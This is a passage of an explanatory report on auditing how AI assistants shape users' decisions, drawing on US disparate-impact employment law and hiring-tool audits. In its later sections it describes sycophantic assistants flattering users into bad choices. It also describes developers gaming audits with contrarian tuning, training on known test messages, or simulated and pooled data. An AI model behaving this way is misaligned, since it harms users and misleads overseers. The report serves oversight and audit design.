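The whole process would fail the four-fifths rule even though every stage would pass it. Later stages could also reduce or reverse the first gap, as they did in *Teal*, so an auditor can't work out the overall gap from callbacks alone.

An audit of hiring alone would have missed how the trucking company in *Teamsters* treated minority workers after it hired them. 83% of its Black employees and 78% of those with Spanish surnames worked in the lower-paid city and service jobs, compared with 39% of its other employees. A city driver who moved to a long-distance job also lost the seniority that protected him from layoffs.

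Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) note in *Auditing the Audits* that an audit of one automated hiring tool in isolation is incomplete, because applicants may face several connected tools as well as human recruiters. Some applicants bypass the tools through personal contacts.

An audit of advice about leaving a job could stop too early if it only counted resignations. A woman who resigns to start a business may later ask the assistant whether to borrow money, then whether to hire someone, and finally whether to close the business. The assistant might give her balanced advice about resigning but then encourage her to keep putting money into a failing company.

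If the auditor follows people into these later decisions and compares users with non-users only among those who resigned, the groups may differ because the assistant influenced who resigned. This is another form of the tainted-control error. The main comparison should include everyone who was in the audit at the start and count people who never resigned as having borrowed nothing for a business. To study the borrowing advice separately, the auditor can randomly assign founders to a version of the assistant when they begin deciding whether to borrow.

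### One tool at many employers

An audit of a single employer can't show how many people are rejected by every employer they apply to. Suppose ten employers each select 50% of white applicants and 40% of Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.8, and everyone applies to all ten. If the employers judge applicants independently, 0.1% of white applicants and 0.6% of Black applicants receive no offers. If the employers all use the same tool in the same way, they select the same people, and 50% of white applicants and 60% of Black applicants receive no offers. Each employer's audit would give an impact ratio of 0.8 in both cases.

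Researchers call this reliance on a single system algorithmic monoculture. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that it can also make employers worse off. In the paper's model, firms take turns hiring the best remaining candidate on a ranked list. A shared algorithm may rank candidates more accurately than any one firm's recruiters, so each firm has reason to adopt it. Yet the firms can end up with worse employees overall than if each had relied on its own recruiters. Independent recruiters make different mistakes, so one firm may recognise a good candidate whom another underrated.

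An auditor needs to follow applicants across employers to measure the problem. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) divide the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the systems failed independently. In the example, all ten employers reject the same 60% of Black applicants, so the result is 0.6 ÷ 0.6¹⁰, or about 99. Real employers' rejections are less uniform, since employers can set different passing scores for the same tool.

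A very popular assistant raises the same problem, because one flaw can affect many users at once. Suppose 1,000 people in similar circumstances each consult a different human adviser, and each adviser has an independent 10% chance of giving bad advice. About 100 people will get bad advice, with a standard deviation of about 9.5. If they all consult one model that has a 10% chance of misjudging this kind of situation, the expected number is still 100, but there is a 90% chance that nobody gets bad advice and a 10% chance that all 1,000 do. An auditor with a large sample of users can estimate one model's effect precisely but learns little about how the next model will behave.

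People can often catch one adviser's mistake by asking another. This helps less if the second adviser is the same model, or a friend who has just consulted it. Switching to another company's assistant may not help much either, since all 102 models that Conlon and Schwardmann tested raised more supporting than opposing considerations on average. An auditor can give the same cases to several assistants and human advisers, then compare how often they all make the same mistake with how often independent advisers would.

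Advice can also have a different effect when everyone follows it. A café owner who cuts prices on an assistant's advice may win customers from the café next door, but if every owner in town gets the same advice, they may all earn less. A trial that randomly assigned individual owners to use the assistant could show the benefit and miss this loss. To measure it, the auditor can randomly assign whole towns to get the assistant or not, then compare the profits of all their cafés, including those whose owners don't use it.

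### Discretion without a single rule

*Watson* extended disparate-impact analysis to discretionary judgements, but four justices added that employees must identify the specific practice behind a statistical gap. This is hard when thousands of managers each decide in their own way.

In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), women who worked for Wal-Mart tried to sue on behalf of more than a million current and former female employees. They argued that the company let local managers decide pay and promotions with little guidance, and that the managers favoured men. The Supreme Court held that the women could not sue as a single class. Five justices concluded that the women had not identified a common practice connecting so many separate decisions, because a gap across a region might come from only some of its stores and managers might have different reasons for their choices. Four disagreed because they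 considered giving managers so much unguided discretion to be a company-wide practice itself. The Court did not decide whether Wal-Mart had discriminated.

The developer of an assistant could make a similar argument, because the assistant writes a different answer for each user. But unlike Wal-Mart's managers, the assistant can answer the same message again after the auditor has changed one component. The auditor could test all eight combinations of two model versions, two system prompts, and memory on or off. If the slant disappears whenever memory is off, the auditor has found a specific practice to examine. A randomised holdout can then test whether turning memory off changes users' decisions.

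Sometimes no single component is responsible. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, instructions to be more supportive had different effects on GPT-4o and GPT-5.2. The problem is greater when other companies build products on a model and add their own instructions, so the auditor should report each product separately.

### Local Law 144 and the missing audits

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, requires employers that use certain automated hiring or promotion tools to have an independent auditor test the tools for bias every year. Employers must publish a summary with impact ratios by race and sex, and tell candidates that they use the tools. The law does not set a minimum ratio.

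New York City's AI hiring law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's rules limit this to three situations: the employer relies on the tool alone, gives its output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human judgement. An employer can therefore decide that the law does not apply because its recruiters give the tool's score no more weight than an interview. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) calls this discretion "unfettered" and cites a count of only 19 published audits in the law's first six months.

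Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching for audits published up to early November 2024. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, which covered about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. An industry report had found that over 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, though the law may not cover much of that software. An earlier study by Wright and colleagues had found 13 different audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Outsiders can't tell whether an employer without a published audit is breaking the law or is exempt, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

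### What the published audits contain

The audits that employers did publish are hard to interpret. At least one impact ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of them. But Gerchick and colleagues found that 83% lacked the race or sex of some applicants, and several lacked it for more applicants than they had it for. To see how much this could matter, the researchers calculated the lowest and highest selection rates a group could have if all the unidentified applicants belonged to it:

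selected ÷ (applicants + unknown) ≤ selection rate ≤ (selected + unknown) ÷ (applicants + unknown)

Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, an impact ratio of 0.9, but the employer does not know the sex of another 60 applicants. If all 60 were women, the women's selection rate could be anywhere from 28% (45/160), if the tool selected none of the 60, to 66% (105/160), if it selected all of them. With the men's rate at 50%, the impact ratio could be anywhere from 0.56 to 1.31.

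By this method, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that the unidentified applicants probably don't all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that these applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the others, the figure fell to 28%. An auditor of an assistant could calculate similar limits when some users don't report whether they resigned.

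For tools that score applicants, the law requires auditors to report the share of each group above the median score, even if the employer interviews only the top few. Suppose two groups of equal size have bell-shaped score distributions with the same spread and averages a fifth of a standard deviation apart. About 54% of one group and 46% of the other score above the median, a ratio of 0.85. If the employer interviews only people at least two standard deviations above the overall median, the rates are 2.9% and 1.8%, a ratio of 0.62. Similarly, an assistant could have a small average effect on how inclined people feel to resign but greatly increase the number who feel sure enough to do it.

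Some of the data had little connection with real applicants. The law lets auditors use test data when they have too few real records, and 16% of the reports did so. In one case the scores came from a random-number generator. The law also lets auditors pool data from several employers, so a company can publish an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants. Audits of HireVue tools posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington seemed to contain results from the same analyses. A developer could similarly make its AI assistant look safer by testing it on simulated users or by pooling data from a risky product with data from a harmless one.

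### How the city enforced the law

The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper. The responsible city agency had checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems.

The city depended mainly on complaints, but 75% of the test calls that the Comptroller's staff made to its hotline never reached the right agency. Even with a working hotline, many problems would have gone unreported, because rejected applicants can't see a tool's impact ratio. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day, but Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action when they published their study in 2025. The agency has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints.

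A similar law for AI assistants should decide which products it covers by something outsiders can check, such as the number of users, so that developers can't exempt themselves by declaring that their product does not influence decisions. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers submit their audits to a public archive and keep old ones available, since some employers had replaced an earlier audit with a new one at the same web address. Developers could submit theirs the same way, with the model version, the dates and the number of users whose outcomes are missing. The regulator could then choose some audits at random and recalculate the results from the original records, without waiting for a complaint.

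## Judging whether a measured effect is a harm

An audit can show that an assistant changed people's decisions without showing that it harmed anyone. In the hypothetical trial of advice about leaving a job, the assistant widened the gap between the two camps from 40 to 55 points. It may have flattered people into bad decisions, or it may have told well-prepared people facts that made leaving sensible. US employment law has a procedure for deciding whether a disparity is unlawful, and most of it can be adapted to advice.

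### The three steps in law

Congress wrote the procedure into Title VII in 1991, partly to correct a Supreme Court ruling from two years earlier. In *Wards Cove v. Atonio*, workers at an Alaskan salmon cannery showed that most people in the cannery jobs were nonwhite and most people in the other jobs were white. The Court held that the workers also had to identify the practice that caused the difference. The employer then only had to produce evidence of a business reason, and the workers had to prove that reason inadequate. Congress kept the requirement to identify the practice but made the employer prove its business reason.

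The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the Justice Department office that advises the executive branch on law, sets out the resulting test:

1. The worker shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.
2. The employer then has to show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with ...".
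3. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact.

### The same steps for advice

A randomised trial measures the change in decisions, which is the first half of step one. The auditor still has to tie that change to a feature of the assistant. Suppose the system prompt tells the assistant to be encouraging, and a third group of users gets a version without that line. If the gap in that group is 44 points, the line accounts for 11 of the 15 extra points and something else for the other four. The 1991 Act lets a worker challenge a whole decision process when nobody can separate its parts. An auditor can likewise identify the whole assistant as the cause if the slant appears only when a certain model, prompt and memory setting work together, although the developer then learns less about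 what to fix.

Step two asks whether good information explains the change, since accurate advice also moves people. The ordinary assistant in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment changed people's decisions and also reduced their errors. To separate the two explanations, the auditor can ask a blinded panel of career advisers to rate each person's case for leaving as strong or weak, using only facts recorded before the advice. These invented figures are for people inclined to leave:

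| Case for leaving | People in each group | Left without an assistant | Left with an informative assistant | Left with a flattering assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 500 | 70% | 92% | 78% |
| Weak | 500 | 50% | 48% | 62% |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 60% | 70% | 70% |

Both assistants raise resignations by 10 points. With the informative one, 110 more people with strong cases for leaving resign, and 10 fewer with weak cases do. With the flattering one, the increases are 40 people with strong cases and 60 with weak ones. The panel could be wrong about what makes a strong case, so the auditor should also give another random group a plain sheet of relevant facts for and against leaving. If the sheet changes decisions about as much as the assistant does, and among the same kinds of people, information is the more likely explanation for the assistant's effect.

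At this step the law puts the burden of proof on the employer. In an audit, there is good reason to put it on the developer, who has the conversations and can rerun the model. The developer should have to show that the people who changed their minds had grounds to. A plausible purpose should not be enough, because one like "Users find encouragement helpful" would excuse almost any slant.

In step three, the auditor checks whether a less sycophantic version would be as useful. Ratings are a poor guide to this, because studies disagree about how much users like flattery. A better measure is whether people got the help they wanted, such as learning how long their savings would last and how much notice they must give. The auditor should decide in advance how large a drop in this measure would be acceptable, say 3 percentage points. Suppose 72% of people using the current version can answer such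 questions correctly afterwards, compared with 71% using the alternative. With 5,000 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is −2.8 to +0.8 points, so the alternative passes because the interval excludes a drop of 3 points or more.

With 500 people in each group, the interval runs from −6.6 to +4.6 points. A critic could correctly report that the two versions did not differ significantly, and the developer could correctly report that a serious loss of usefulness remained possible, so the study would not settle whether such a loss had occurred.

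### Judging decisions that have no right answer

To judge whether an assistant's effect on a decision was harmful, an auditor can consider whether the user later regretted the decision, whether it fit the user's own earlier goals, whether the beliefs behind it were accurate, and whether it harmed other people. These criteria are needed because there is no record of the right answer to a question such as whether a particular person should have resigned.

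The advantage of measuring regret is that users judge their own choices. A year later, the auditor asks everyone in both groups, including those who stayed, whether they would make the same choice again. Suppose 700 of 1,000 people with the assistant left and 20% of them regret it, while 10% of the 300 who stayed regret staying. That makes 170 people with regrets. Of 1,000 people without the assistant, 600 left and 15% of them regret it, while 10% of the 400 who stayed regret staying. That makes 130, so the assistant has added 40 people with regrets per 1,000.

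Those 40 regrets might still have come from good advice. An assistant that encourages reasonable risks will lead to more failures and more successes, so the auditor should also count the people who are very glad of what they did. Flattery can do harm without causing regret, because people who still believe what misled them, like most of those in the study by Sharma and colleagues, have no reason to regret acting on it. A rise in regret with no matching rise in satisfaction is therefore fairly good evidence of harm, but an absence of regret is weak evidence of safety.

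An auditor can judge harm by people's own goals. Before people get advice, the auditor asks them to rank what they want from work, such as a steady income, independence or time with their children, and later checks whether their decisions served those goals. This would catch an assistant that talked someone into a risky business when she most wanted to keep paying the mortgage. However, a good conversation can change what a person wants. Someone might realise that she had been chasing a salary to please her parents, and an auditor who used her original ranking would count acting on that realisation as a harm.

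One remedy is to show her the old list of goals a year later, along with the considerations the assistant left out, and ask whether she stands by the change. Some people will defend any choice they have lived with for a year, so the auditor should also ask the same question of people who changed their goals without the assistant, and compare how many in each group stand by the change.

Even a decision with no right answer usually rests on beliefs that the auditor can check. A founder has some idea of the chance that her business will last two years. If she puts it at p and the true chance is q, the expected value of her Brier score, a standard measure of error in forecasts, is:

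(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

If similar businesses survive 45% of the time, a founder who forecasts an 80% chance of survival has an expected Brier score of 0.37, while one who forecasts 50% has 0.25. Lower scores are better, so an assistant that pushes its users' forecasts from 50% to 80% has misled them, regardless of what they do next.

A more accurate forecast does not guarantee a better result, because optimism may help some founders persist. It also does not settle whether to start a business, since two people who both believe theirs has a 45% chance of surviving can reasonably decide differently. Only people who start a business find out whether it survives, so the auditor cannot check the forecasts of those who don't. The auditor can partly fill this gap by asking everyone to forecast something they will all learn, such as their own income in a year.

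The other three criteria can all be satisfied even when someone other than the user is harmed. A user's husband may have co-signed the mortgage, or a user's failing café may owe its staff wages. Cheng and colleagues found that a supportive chatbot left people less willing to apologise after a quarrel than a disapproving one did. Part of that harm falls on the other person in the quarrel.

Advisers normally owe loyalty to the person who asks. A woman who leaves a violent partner makes him unhappy, and an audit that counted his unhappiness would penalise good advice. The auditor should count losses that people are entitled to complain about, such as unpaid wages or physical danger, but not disappointment.

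Deciding what people are entitled to complain about is a moral judgement, so auditors can be accused of replacing the user's values with their own. An auditor who thinks salaried work is prudent may see harm in every resignation. The accusation is partly fair even before there are results, because choosing to study people who quit their jobs too soon, rather than people who stayed too long, reflects a view of which mistake is worse.

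Auditors can limit the problem but not remove it. They judge regret and prior goals by the user's standards, and accuracy by the facts, so these three criteria depend less on the auditor's own preferences than harm to others does. Publishing the result for each criterion separately, with no combined score, lets readers weigh the criteria themselves. The auditor should use the word "harm" only when good information does not explain the change in decisions and at least one of the four criteria counts against the assistant. Other changes in decisions are worth reporting as influence.

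### The dispute over proof by outcomes

The US government now rejects much of the legal practice that these steps come from. In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which objects that disparate-impact liability creates a "near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination wherever groups have different outcomes (quoted by the Justice Department). The order told all agencies to "deprioritize enforcement" of disparate-impact rules, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program. That September, the EEOC directed its staff to close charges based only on disparate impact and send the workers notices of their right to sue.

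On 9 June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel went further and concluded that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional. Its main argument is that nearly every job requirement affects some group more than another, so an employer who fears liability for the difference has a reason to choose people by race to eliminate it. The government may not discriminate by race, and in the office's view it may not pressure employers to do so either.

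The office's leading example is *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a 2009 Supreme Court case. The fire department of New Haven, Connecticut, set an exam for promotions, and white candidates did better than others. The city threw out the results because it feared a disparate-impact claim. The Court held that this was itself discrimination, because the city lacked a "strong basis in evidence" for believing it would lose such a claim.

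The Office of Legal Counsel would keep disparate impact only as a way to "smoke out intentional discrimination", and would change each step of the test. From the start of a case, workers would need stronger proof that the challenged practice caused the disparity. Courts would presume practices are job-related, and an employer would only have to show that a practice is "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid business purpose. Workers would also need specific evidence of an available alternative that serves the employer equally well.

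*EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Husch Blackwell, summarises a 1 July reply from former EEOC leaders, who argue that the opinion ignores both the statute and Supreme Court precedent. Since 1964 Title VII has prohibited practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of opportunities, and that wording is about effects. The former officials also object that the opinion relies on a concurrence in *Ricci* that Justice Scalia wrote alone and ignores how the majority reconciled the two kinds of claim. They say it identifies no evidence that the established rules push employers into decisions based on race.

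In *Ricci*, a city reacted to a disparity in the way the Office of Legal Counsel fears employers will, but the Court forbade that reaction and left disparate-impact law in place. One city is weak evidence of what employers generally do. The claim that the law reaches only likely intentional discrimination is harder to defend, because in *Griggs* the Court ruled against Duke Power without disputing the finding that the company had no intention to discriminate. The present Court could narrow that precedent, but until it does, workers can still sue, and the Office's opinion does not bind federal courts, as Husch Blackwell points out.

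In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026), former EEOC chair Charlotte Burrows argues for outcome-based proof when employers use hiring software, because automated systems can reject qualified people for reasons that nobody, including the employer, can adequately explain. This argument applies at least as well to assistants. Training can produce a slant that no one at the company wanted, so a search for intent would usually find nothing.

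### Where the Uniform Guidelines stand

The Uniform Guidelines of 1978, the source of the four-fifths rule, are close to repeal. The EEOC planned to issue a final rescission in November 2026, effective January 2027, according to the National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026). The White House received rescissions from the EEOC and the Justice Department on 16 October, and its list of rules under review, *Executive Order Review Search Results*, still showed both as pending later that month. Neither agency appears to have issued a final rule by early December. The federal government's personnel office has already removed references to the Guidelines from its hiring regulations, effective 31 July, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations*.

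The duty to keep records under the Guidelines is being handled separately. DirectEmployers (2026), an employers' association, reports that on 24 June the White House approved the EEOC's collection of this information until June 2029. But the EEOC's agenda includes a proposal to end the duty, and that proposal would first have to go through public comment.

Repeal would remove the agencies' official method for showing that a test is job-related, but the three-step legal test would remain because it is in the statute. According to the National Law Review, courts may keep using the Guidelines' principles as established practice. Whether or not they do, repeal would matter little to an auditor of assistants, because the four-fifths rule was already a poor fit for groups that differ in their leanings.

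### Gaming the audit

Unlike the constitutional argument, the argument about incentives does apply to assistants. A developer judged only on divergence could make its assistant argue against whatever the user was inclined to do. Suppose this lowered resignations from 60% to 52% among people inclined to leave and raised them from 20% to 28% among people inclined to stay. The gap between the groups would fall from 40 points to 24, which would look like a large improvement, even though the assistant had argued against good and bad plans alike.

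A matched-pair test would expose the trick, because the contrarian assistant's advice still depends on the user's leaning, just in the opposite direction. Comparing strong and weak cases would also expose it, because the assistant would talk people out of good plans as readily as bad ones. Advice too vague to influence anyone would fail a test of what users had learned.

The audit therefore has to score accuracy and usefulness alongside divergence, and a developer should not get credit for a smaller gap if accuracy or usefulness has fallen. Even then, a company that knows the test messages can train its model to handle them well. Auditors should keep some messages secret, replace them regularly and check that the results agree with what happens to real users. As a further safeguard, *Ricci* suggests that a gap alone should prompt the developer to investigate, and that the developer should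 change the assistant only once there is good evidence that the gap reflects bad advice.

### Who should run and publish audits

An audit needs the developer's cooperation, because only the developer can run a randomised holdout on its own users. But a developer can't credibly audit itself, so an independent team should choose the outcome and baseline, analyse the decisions and publish the results whatever they are. A fund that all large developers pay into could choose and pay the team, so that no auditor depends on a good relationship with the company it examines.

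In December 2025 a bipartisan group of state attorneys general wrote to major AI developers about sycophantic and delusional outputs. Among other safeguards, they asked the companies to let independent third parties evaluate models before release and publish their findings without the company's approval. The letter creates no legal duty, although its signatories enforce their states' consumer-protection laws. Evaluation before release would miss most of what an outcome audit measures, because users have not yet made any decisions with the new version. For an outcome audit, the same access would have to continue after launch.

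Existing duties under Title VII and New York City's Local Law 144 apply to employers' own selection practices, not to a chatbot's advice to the public. Outcome audits of assistants are voluntary for now, and readers will have to judge the results without a regulator's help.

Several signs should make a reader distrust a published audit:

- It presents thumbs-up ratings, stated intentions or simulated users as evidence of what people decided.
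- It does not name the alternative it compared the assistant with, or the auditor chose that alternative after seeing the results.
- The model version, system prompt or dates are missing.
- It leaves out how many people dropped out of each group.
- It reports "no significant difference" without an interval.
- It gives the change in the gap between camps but no average shift, or no measure of accuracy and usefulness.
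- The developer could have stopped publication.
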